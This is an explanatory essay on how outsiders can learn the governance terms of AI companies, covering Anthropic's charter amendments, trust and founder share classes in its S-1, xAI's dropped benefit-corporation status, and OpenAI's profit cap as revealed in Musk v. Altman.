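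More than two years later, loops read the charter in much the same way in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. By then Anthropic had amended it again, in September 2026, to prepare for its stock-market listing. For the new version, loops linked to another LessWrong post from that autumn, *Anthropic's updated certificate of incorporation*. According to loops, the Class T stock could become ordinary stock only with both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares.

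This was hard to reconcile with the drafting lawyers' statement that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees. loops found no such override in the charter, so presumed that the trust agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

The charter is good evidence that any override was in another document, but weaker evidence that the document was the trust agreement. Delaware law requires a separate class vote, so a charter amendment to strip the Class T stock of its powers would ordinarily need the trust's approval. If stockholders had an override, it probably worked by controlling how the trust gave that approval. For example, a private document could require the trustees to consent once enough stockholders asked. The charter would still require the trust's consent, but the trustees could not refuse it.

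That document could have been the trust agreement or the Voting Agreement. Its percentages probably matched the charter's, because the lawyers described a single set of amendment processes, but outsiders had no way to check this when loops wrote on 7 October 2026.

In 2024, Stein-Perlman similarly expected most of the company's and stockholders' power over the trust to come from the trust agreement, particularly their right to enforce it. An adviser later reassured him about that right, but he had not verified the advice.

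### What changed from one version to the next

Because Delaware keeps every version of a charter, outsiders can also look for changes. Stein-Perlman shared the versions he had obtained in an online folder. After someone asked for an Anthropic equivalent to the mission statements OpenAI's nonprofit files with the US tax authority, Willison (2026) used the folder to check whether Anthropic's stated mission had changed.

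The wording of the mission in Anthropic's charter changed once. In 2021 the charter committed the company to developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions up to 2024 replaced those words with "the long term benefit of humanity". CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quoted the newer wording from an amended charter of 7 May 2026. Both wordings are so broad that it is hard to think of a decision that one would permit and the other would forbid. But outsiders can use the records to confirm, without relying on the company, that the wording was the same in 2026 as in 2024.

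The records also suggest that the mission statement had less protection than the trust. In his outline of the 2024 charter, Stein-Perlman wrote that changing the provisions on Class T stock or the article on amendments required the special stockholder vote and the approval of 75% of the board. The mission is in a different article, and he mentioned no special vote for it. If there was none, Anthropic could have rewritten its mission with an ordinary majority of the board and the voting stock. Directors elected by the trust could still have resisted, at least while they held most of the seats.

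Sometime between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic made a more important change that attracted less attention. It added the clause under which matters listed in the private Investors' Rights Agreement could need approval from either the investor-elected director or at least 61% of the serving directors. The trust's directors would fall short of that threshold with three of five seats (60%) or with four of seven on the later, larger board (57%). They therefore could not approve a listed matter without the agreement of at least one director the trust had not elected.

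The clause hardly weakened the trust if the list covered only technical matters, such as the terms of new stock, but if the list included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's majority gave it much less power than it seemed to.

The clause had been on file for months before a reader of the March 2025 charter pointed it out online. Stein-Perlman, who had probably done more than anyone else outside Anthropic to collect the charters, had by then uploaded nearly every version. He replied that he had not known about the clause and had not compared the versions carefully. He also thought that Anthropic's own lawyers and advisers were probably the only lawyers who had read the charter. Public filing makes a change discoverable, but charters are long and technical, so outsiders can still miss it.

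The September 2026 charter no longer contained the clause. According to loops, the investors' director may still have had the power, because the Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave that director some special rights. If so, removing the clause from the charter made the arrangement harder to see and may have left the power unchanged.

loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before its listing, to give its founders special voting rights, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) soon confirmed that plan. Anyone who relied on the 2024 charter in late 2026 would have been several versions behind.

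### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a public commitment disappeared altogether, and hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed for more than a year. xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, it did so as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to Delaware's PBC. Its stated aim was "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder also reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year and the company to publish a report on its impact.

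xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, according to its filings with Nevada's secretary of state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, later found the filings, and the news channel CNBC reported on them in August 2025. About fifteen months had passed. In the meantime xAI had merged with X, Musk's social media company, without restoring the status.

During those months, people continued to describe xAI as a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) did so on 5 May 2025, almost a year after the change, in an article on OpenAI's plan to adopt the same legal form. That same month, Marc Toberoff, who represented Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI, called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk" in a court filing, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC's report.

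Toberoff's error shows that a second-hand statement of a company's legal status can be wrong even when the source has strong reasons to get it right. He was a lawyer working for the company's founder and was making a statement to a court, so a reader could sensibly have trusted him over an undated web page.

Nevada lists each company's filings by date on a public website, so checking would not have been difficult. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal made five weeks after X.AI Corp. was formed, shows two filings, the articles of incorporation and an initial list, both dated 9 March 2023. Someone who returned to the page after May 2024 could have looked for new entries. The 2023 list gives only each filing's type, number and date, not whether the company is a benefit corporation, so they would also have had to open the documents.

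MediaPost wrote that xAI had failed to deliver annual reports on its social and environmental impact while it was a benefit corporation. After May 2024, an outsider who noticed a missing report would have needed the state's records to tell whether the company was neglecting a duty or no longer had one.

It is less clear how much protection the public lost. xAI's stated aim did not mention AI safety, and critics say that Nevada law makes it hard for shareholders to hold directors to account. MediaPost, citing CNBC, reported that a month after dropping the status, xAI began powering its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with dozens of natural gas turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later sued over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act. xAI might well have installed the turbines as a benefit corporation too, despite the suggestive timing. The status would have required it to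 consider and report on its environmental effects, but would not have forbidden the project.

The filings show when xAI changed its status, but not why. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused the company of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. xAI did not answer questions about the change. CNBC described Musk's move as secretive and noted that even his attorney seemed unaware of it. xAI may have kept the change from people who would have objected, or nobody there may have thought it important enough to mention to the attorney.

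## What Anthropic's stock-market registration disclosed

Outsiders could get Anthropic's charter from state records, but not the private agreements behind it. On 26 October 2026, the company publicly filed a Form S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. A company must file one before it offers shares to the public and attach its charter and certain other documents as exhibits. Rijo counted 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing. The last two, numbered 99.1 and 99.2, are "the trust and founder agreements".

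Anthropic filed a copy of the LTBT's trust agreement and a copy of the founders' agreement, which is presumably the operating agreement of Founder LLC, the company through which the co-founders vote. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including chip prices and revenue targets. Rijo's inventory mentions no gaps in the trust and founder agreements, but it doesn't confirm that Anthropic filed them whole or that anyone had signed the copies. Founder LLC was to receive its share only just before the offering closed, so its agreement may have been a form for the founders to sign later. Anyone relying on the absence of a clause would first need to confirm that neither exhibit has omissions and that the parties signed the same text.

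The filing also included an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Under earlier charters, a private list in the Investors' Rights Agreement determined which matters the trust's directors could not approve by themselves. Readers can now look for such a list, although Anthropic may have changed it before filing. Rijo's inventory has no document called the Voting Agreement, which the old charter relied on to define "Founders". Companies usually end such agreements when they go public.

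The registration has five charter and bylaw exhibits. Companies going public commonly file both their current charter and the one that will replace it at the listing, so a reader has to check that they have the right one.

### Five classes of stock

The new structure has five classes of common stock, of which only Class A was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic sets out their rights on the cover of the prospectus:

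| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Election and removal of the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC | Matters put to stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | Matters put to stockholders generally, with one vote per share | Yes |
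| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The board has seven seats. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove four of the directors, a majority. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, the trust elects only three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. The report adds that the founders are expected to control that committee.

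Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to choose a company's board nominees. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Amodei, one of the founders, therefore has a say in whether the trust's fourth choice joins the board.

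If the trust's three directors and the three elected by stockholders disagree, the seventh director decides. Neither side can pick or dismiss that person alone. If they can't agree on a candidate, the seat stays empty and the board may split 3–3. Under the charter of September 2026, the chief executive broke ties. If the new charter kept that rule, an empty seat would favour the founders and give them less reason to approve a candidate they disliked. In describing the September charter, loops counted four seats for the trust and didn't mention that both sides had to agree on any of them. If that description was complete, the trust entered the listing with less control over the board than it had a few weeks earlier.

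### How the founders' share works

Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, while Class A carries the other 49.9%. Class F therefore has about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, and its vote count rises when Anthropic issues more Class A shares. With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, it would have about 10.04 billion votes; with 12 billion, it would have about 12.05 billion. Selling new stock can't dilute its voting power, whereas the founders' ordinary shares had no such protection under the old charter.

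The 50.1% voting share belongs to Founder LLC, whose seven members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. A majority decides, so four members can decide how the whole share is voted, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

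When the founders deadlock, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's review of the filing. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split 3–3 over a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40. The ordinary stockholders therefore decide the outcome, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

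The founders have other votes too. The revised prospectus lists 241 to 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven, about 1.7 billion in all, including certain stock options. According to Rijo, two charities have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. These extra votes hardly matter in an ordinary election, which Class F can win alone, but they could matter in any vote that needs a supermajority.

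### Founder control entered during the confidential drafts

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The SEC lets companies keep their drafts confidential while its staff review and comment on them, as long as the companies file publicly at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors. Anthropic's confidential period lasted 21 weeks. The company amended the draft five times before the public filing, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and amended the public version on 2 November.

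The first draft contained no founder share. According to Legal 500, the trust held control at that stage, and a later confidential amendment added Class F. Outsiders heard about the plan in September, first from The Information and then from Reuters. The Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, described a leaked copy of the draft.

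This was close to a quiet amendment, though not strictly one, because a draft prospectus doesn't change the rules in force. Anthropic planned the largest known change to its control structure since it created the trust, and for months the public could learn of it only through leaks. The earlier drafts are now on EDGAR, the SEC's online database, so anyone can find the version in which Class F first appears. The company's private agreements from before the listing have no comparable public record of drafts.

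Anthropic justifies the change by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares. Both statements fit a company that wants protection from shareholders who care mostly about profit. Neither addresses who should restrain the founders if they drift from the mission themselves. That is the trust's job, so it matters a great deal whether the founders can overrule it.

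### Ways to change or override the trust

Outsiders had pieced together ways to bypass the trust, some of which date from before the listing. These may no longer work in the same way, but they suggest what to look for in the new charter and the trust agreement.

| Route | Votes and consents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees agree with stockholders | The trustees, and a stockholder vote of unstated size | Morley and colleagues, 2023 |
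| Trustees agree with directors | Both groups, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board | Morley and colleagues, 2023 |
| Stockholders act alone | A supermajority of unstated size | Morley and colleagues, 2023 |
| Class T stock becomes ordinary stock | The trust, and a supermajority of several classes | The September 2026 charter, as loops read it |
| Founders and employees overrule the trust | The two groups together | Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 |
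| Company amends its charter | The board, a majority of the voting stock, and normally the Class T stock if the change harms its powers | Delaware's corporation statute |

Stockholders reportedly still had the power to act alone when the confidential review began. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

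The listing made it hard to keep the old voting rules unchanged. Two of the three groups in the group vote held preferred stock, which ordinarily converts into common stock when a company lists. Anthropic had to replace the group vote, abandon it, or define the groups differently.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the S-1 closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, this is the most important route in the table, because the people the trust is supposed to supervise could use it.

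The prospectus cover gives his reading some support. The founders can't overrule the trust with the 50.1% alone, since Class F votes in the election of directors other than the Class T directors. Anthropic also created a class of stock for employees that votes "only on certain limited matters", which would be odd unless some of those matters were important. Mowshowitz also reports that Class E expires when Class F does, as one would expect if the company designed them to vote together.

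But the cover doesn't list the limited matters or give the size of the vote. "Overrule" could also mean anything from reversing one decision about a director to rewriting the trust agreement or ending the trust, which would be much more serious. His conclusion is therefore plausible, but the cover alone can't confirm it. To check it, a reader would need the list of matters and the vote each one requires, which should be in the new charter or the trust agreement.

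### A vote with numbers

Suppose first that Anthropic had kept the old 85% pooled vote and applied it to the new general vote, without counting Class E. Assume 10 billion Class A shares and treat the founders' 1.7 billion as voting shares. Only the founders' figure comes from the prospectus.

- Class F supplies 50.1 percentage points.
- The founders' Class A shares supply 17% of the remaining 49.9 points, or about 8.5.
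- Together they have 58.6 points and need another 26.4.
- Everyone else holds 41.4 points, so the founders need support from about 64% of the other Class A votes.

Employees would have to own nearly two thirds of the remaining voting shares to supply that on their own, which seems unlikely at a company with large outside investors and newly listed stock. So if founders and employees can overrule the trust without anyone else, the rule probably counts Class E in some special way.

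Now suppose an override requires the Class F share and two thirds of all Class E votes. Both this rule and the following figures are invented. There are 90 million Class E votes, so an override needs 60 million. Employees with 54 million votes support it and employees with 36 million oppose it. Four founders can secure the Class F vote, but the override fails because the employees who support it are 6 million votes short.

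Over the next year, opponents with 12 million votes leave for other AI companies. Anthropic's employee stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival, as Rijo reported. The total falls to 78 million votes, and the number needed to win falls to 52 million. The same supporters, with 54 million votes, now win without anyone changing their mind or amending a document.

Mowshowitz writes that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Early employees with large holdings could therefore have many more votes than recent recruits, and a few hundred of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees (as of September 2026) might control the employee vote. Such a group could still be a check on the founders, since someone who has pledged most of their shares has less personal money at stake and may have joined because of the mission. But these employees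 also work for the founders, and may owe much of their influence to them.

### When Class F or Class T ends

Class F has no fixed end date, according to Legal 500. The Standard reports that it ends once most of the co-founders are no longer involved. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. With seven seats, two or three come up for election each year. Even a buyer with enough stock to win every stockholder vote would need several annual meetings to replace all the directors whom stockholders elect.

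Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company by then, which follows if his account of the override is right. Class E expires when Class F does, and after that nobody could use the founders' and employees' route. The trust would face scattered Class A holders instead of a united bloc with 50.1%. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, so he doesn't assume that its control would make Anthropic safer.

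The opposite order, in which the Class T share ends while Class F remains, is more worrying for the mission. Unless the charter says otherwise, the four board seats that Class T had filled would go to the general vote, where the founders have 50.1%. A successful override could therefore let the founders elect the whole board.

Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T stock, with the stated aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The Standard reports that directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the stock. This falls back on the duties of a public benefit corporation, which leave directors a great deal of discretion.

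The listing made it easier to sue over those duties, because stockholders of a listed company need only $2 million of stock to do so. At a private company they would need 2% of the stock, which would be $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported Anthropic expected.

### What the 2023 summaries left readers expecting

The prospectus and the descriptions from 2023 agree on the trust's basic purpose. Both describe financially disinterested trustees who elect most of the board and leave others to run the company. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that its leaders had reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

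The balance of power around the trust differs from what the 2023 post implied. The post suggested that the trust would choose its majority of directors by itself, and it did not mention a founders' share with half the general vote. Morley and colleagues explained the stockholders' override as a protection for stockholders. If founders and employees now hold the override, it protects a different group against the trustees. A mission lock is supposed to hold against both owners and managers. This change would strengthen the lock against outside investors, who would find it harder to remove the trust for costing them money, and weaken it against the company's managers, who would find it easier to remove the trust for getting in their way.

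The founders' share did not exist in 2023, and Anthropic had said that it might revise the arrangement, so the share's later addition does not make the 2023 accounts false.

According to the prospectus cover, Class T has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The trust can influence most decisions only through the directors it elects, one of whom needs the committee's consent. Even shortly before the filing, the trust's powers were easy to misunderstand. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published on 22 October in the Wall Street Journal section of the Swiss magazine Bilanz, called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions.

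Legal scholars have been cautious about how much the arrangement can achieve. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters in a story carried by Head Topics that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on issues such as safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Legal scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing with Frazier (2026) in the podcast episode *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, and the programme notes describe the structure as an "experiment in corporate governance".

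### What Anthropic must disclose as a listed company

Anthropic has had to keep investors informed since it listed on 19 November 2026. The most relevant SEC rules are those for Item 601 of Regulation S-K, which determines which documents a company must attach to its filings, and Form 8-K, which companies must use to report particular events, usually within four business days.

Item 601 requires a listed company to file its complete charter and bylaws, the documents that define its security holders' rights, and its material contracts. The company may redact terms in a material contract if they are not material and it treats them as private or confidential. It must mark each redaction, and the SEC's staff can ask to see the redacted terms. The company decides first which terms qualify, so the rule doesn't guarantee that outsiders see everything important. But a company would struggle to argue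 that the vote needed to abolish a controlling trust was immaterial.

Anthropic would now find it much harder to change its charter or bylaws quietly. If it amends either document without first disclosing the proposal in a proxy statement, Item 5.03 of Form 8-K requires it to report the date and describe the change, including any previous provision. This is a large improvement for bylaws, which Anthropic did not have to file before. When Class A holders vote on a charter amendment, they must also receive a public proxy or information statement beforehand, so outsiders would learn of the proposal before it took effect. Delaware's filing system alone doesn't ensure this.

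The company must report the results of stockholder votes, and Item 5.07 treats a request for stockholders' written consent as a vote. If founders and employees used their stock to overrule the trust, the public would probably find out within days. It might not find out in advance, because the rules on proxy statements protect holders of registered stock, and Class E and Class F were not part of the public offering.

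The company must also report promptly when a director leaves or a new one is elected outside a stockholders' meeting. This should prevent a repeat of the long uncertainty over whether the trust had filled its board seats. Form 8-K has no equivalent item for the trustees, so under that form alone their departures could again go unannounced for months, unless the company considered the change important enough to report or it amounted to a change of control.

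### Whether a change to the private agreements would trigger notice

If the trustees and everyone else whose consent is necessary amended the trust agreement without changing the charter, Item 5.03 wouldn't apply, because the trust agreement isn't a charter or bylaws. Items 1.01 and 3.03 might. Item 1.01 covers a material amendment to a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business, if the agreement creates rights or obligations for the company. Item 3.03 covers material changes to the documents that define the rights of registered stock, which here means Class A.

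Anthropic set up the trust and, according to Morley and colleagues, can enforce the trust agreement, which is a good argument for applying Item 1.01 to an important amendment. But Anthropic numbered the agreement's exhibit 99.1. Item 601 assigns the number 10 to material contracts and 99 to additional exhibits that a company chooses to file, so Anthropic may not have regarded the trust agreement as a material contract that it had to file. The number doesn't settle the legal question, and there may be a more mundane explanation, but it gives outsiders a reason not to count on a report of an amendment within four days.

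If the parties sign an amendment on Monday 6 March 2028 and Item 1.01 applies, Anthropic must report it by Friday. If Anthropic only has to attach the amendment to its next quarterly report, outsiders may wait about two months. If the first mention is in the annual report, they may wait a year. Item 601 requires companies to file amendments to exhibits in their periodic reports, except where the rules would no longer require the original exhibit. That exception could cover every amendment to a document filed by choice.

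Anthropic would find it difficult to keep an amendment that reduced the trust's power over the board out of the public record for long, because it has to describe its stock and the control of the company in regular filings and can be liable for misleading investors. Smaller changes are easier to miss, such as shortening the trustees' terms, altering who must consult whom about appointments, or narrowing the information that trustees can demand. Each could make the trustees less independent, but a company could argue in good faith that none was material to investors, who mainly care about the value of their shares.

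Changes to the Founder LLC agreement are probably even harder for outsiders to see. The LLC's members are the founders, and if Anthropic is not a party to the agreement, an amendment may not count as the company's own agreement under Item 1.01. Yet the agreement determines who directs 50.1% of the general vote, because it sets who counts as a continuing founder and how many of them must agree. An amendment that handed control to a new group could require a report under Item 5.01, which covers changes of control that the company knows about. Raising the threshold from a simple majority to five votes out of seven might not require a report, although it would let three founders block what four could previously decide.

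Control can also shift without an amendment. Suppose four founders oppose a proposal to weaken the trust and three support it. If two of the opponents then leave Anthropic, they lose their votes in Founder LLC, and the three supporters can outvote the remaining two and direct the Class F share. Anthropic would have to report the departure of Dario or Daniela Amodei within four days, because both are directors. It would not have to meet that deadline for the other five founders, who are not on the board, unless they held one of the senior posts that Form 8-K lists or their leaving changed who controlled the company.

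## What litigation and leaks revealed about OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI was still a private company when outsiders first read parts of its internal agreements, so no securities rule required it to publish them. Those parts became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and a leak of company documents to the news site Vox.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors while the nonprofit kept control. From then until a restructuring in October 2025, the company's mission lock depended largely on the private contracts of that subsidiary and its successors. There were probably many of these contracts, since each affiliated company or partnership would normally have its own agreement. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing, lists at least 16 such affiliates, including OpenAI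 Global, LLC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC and Aestas LLC.

### How a lawsuit makes private documents public

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, first sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, and Sam Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

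During discovery, before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Most of this material stays with the lawyers. A document enters the court record when a party attaches it to a motion or offers it as an exhibit at trial. A party that wants to keep it from the public must ask the judge to seal all or part of it, and the judge can later unseal it. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence a few months before the Musk trial, but Heath, a technology columnist, noted that the depositions among them were incomplete.

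Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave the public good access to the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. But the order also limited which documents could become public this way. The parties could use only exhibits already on their lists, and Musk and OpenAI had 24 hours each to present everything, while Microsoft had eight. The judge also told the parties to discuss sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents. The order doesn't identify those documents, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any of them concerned OpenAI's governance.

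On 25 March the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred defence witnesses from testifying that OpenAI had relied on a prominent law firm's independent investigation, apparently the investigation into Altman's dismissal in 2023. The judge also saw no basis for admitting five related exhibits, because the jury would have needed "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Applying the rules of evidence this way was sensible for a trial, but it kept papers on a central episode in OpenAI's governance from the jury.

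The parties' choices probably had the most influence on what the litigation revealed. Musk's lawyers wanted documents suggesting that OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. OpenAI's lawyers wanted documents showing that Musk had known about the for-profit plans for years and had sued too late. Neither side had much reason to spend its limited hours on who could amend an operating agreement, which is what someone assessing a mission lock would most want to know.

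### What the exhibits contained

The most informative exhibit on mission and control was a term sheet for OpenAI LP that Altman emailed to Musk on 31 August 2018. A term sheet summarizes a proposed investment before lawyers write the binding agreement. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes several passages. OpenAI told prospective investors that its mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It said that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without owing them anything. The nonprofit directors' fiduciary duties would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit". In a warning box, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

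As written, this is a much stronger commitment than a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. But the term sheet predates OpenAI LP's launch by about six months, and the parties could have changed the terms before they signed. The quoted passages also don't cover who could amend the final agreement.

Even people who had the term sheet disagreed about its significance. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read it the day it arrived and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, later cross-examined Musk about what he had read in it. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk also testified during this questioning that he had not objected to investments in the subsidiary in 2019 and 2021, since the investors' returns were capped.

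Other exhibits recorded safeguards that OpenAI's founders proposed. In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Coverage of the trial does not appear to quote the bylaws, so an outsider would need to see them to learn whether this rule was adopted.

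The exhibits also included the nonprofit's founding certificate, its 2018 Charter (a statement of principles, despite the name) and a September 2017 certificate for a public benefit corporation. The 2017 certificate dates from the founders' failed negotiations over a for-profit company, so it probably never governed the OpenAI that the public knows. A reader who saw it without the surrounding emails could easily mistake it for a current document.

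Text messages from May 2023 show that even Musk, a co-founder, could learn little from outside about how OpenAI's companies related to the original nonprofit and what rights Microsoft had. To find out, he arranged for his lawyer, Alex Spiro, to read the documents at OpenAI's headquarters, which members of the public could not do.

The trial also produced evidence about control that no governing document would have contained. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged messages from November 2023 in which he had vetoed some candidates for the nonprofit's board and approved others (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Both accounts can be true, and an outsider who read the full bylaws would have learned who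 had the legal power to choose directors, but not that Nadella was vetting the candidates.

Coverage of the trial does not appear to quote any OpenAI company's operating agreement. One may be among the thousands of pages on the docket, or under seal. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract".

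### The profit cap

OpenAI's best-known financial safeguard was a cap on returns to investors and employees. When it announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, OpenAI said the nonprofit would own everything above the cap. The company expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit, a charity with a duty to humanity.

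The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Many people thought the 100x cap applied to every investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, corrected this mistake, which its writer had also made. OpenAI's announcement had described a cap "negotiated in advance on a per-limited partner basis" and had predicted lower multiples in later rounds. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was in "single digits now". The caps were therefore set in separate private agreements, and the public knew the number only for the earliest ones.

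In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. According to the forum post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change.

Those reports gained support three years later, on 11 May 2026, when Musk's lawyers showed the jury a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written to its board in January 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) and The Next Web both reported that the memo included a figure of $92 billion. Luciano-Adams reported that this was Microsoft's "target redemption amount" on a total investment of $13 billion, and that the target would rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it.

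This target is very probably the profit cap under its contractual name. The 20% rate and the 2025 start match the press reports, and $92 billion is about seven times $13 billion, a multiple that fits Altman's "single digits".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every target, including $6.08 billion for the nonprofit on intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. The nonprofit's target was 100 times that valuation, the same multiple as the first investors had, but only 2.2% of the total. The nonprofit would also receive whatever was left after everyone had reached their targets, and Schizer pointed out that the annual increases would reduce this remainder.

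The table shows how fast the remainder could shrink if OpenAI eventually has $500 billion to distribute and all the targets grow by 20% a year. It ignores inflation and any payments already made.

| Annual increases so far | Total of all targets | Left over for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $275 billion | $225 billion |
| 1 | $330 billion | $170 billion |
| 2 | $396 billion | $104 billion |
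| 3 | $475 billion | $25 billion |
| 4 | $570 billion | Nothing |

The nonprofit loses nothing by waiting under a fixed cap, but if the cap rises 20% a year, the amount available has to grow at the same rate just to keep the nonprofit's share of it steady. A company could truthfully call itself "capped-profit" under either arrangement.

There is a reasonable case for the increases. Investors usually expect a higher return when they have to wait longer for it, and a fixed limit would have made OpenAI a less attractive investment the longer it took to succeed. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could as easily have earned nothing or lost money, and that it had taken the risk when nobody else would. Outsiders could have weighed these arguments in 2023 if OpenAI had published the terms.

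Exactly when the change happened and who approved it are still unclear. Smith's memo shows that the increases were part of Microsoft's expected terms by January 2023. The Economist described a change to an existing rule, which suggests that earlier investors also benefited, but the memo covers only Microsoft. The investors gained from a higher cap, and OpenAI needed their money, so only the nonprofit had a clear financial reason to object. No published record shows whether its board voted on the change or what the nonprofit received in return.

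The clause itself also does not seem to have become public. Lawyers, witnesses and journalists have described it, and some details rest on inference. For example, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in under four years. That is correct if each 20% increase applies to the previous year's total, but doubling would take five years if each applied to the original $92 billion. A reader with access to the clause could easily check which calculation it uses.

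The change fits the definition of a quiet amendment because OpenAI did not announce it, though reporters found out before the first increase was due. At most one increase probably took effect. The *November update* (2025) from the Not For Private Gain campaign records that OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in October 2025, and that the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the cap. The public learned Microsoft's cap about six months after it had ceased to apply.

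### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

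The court therefore never decided what OpenAI's agreements required or whether its leaders had broken them. Neither the verdict nor the exhibits prove whether the company kept its promises.

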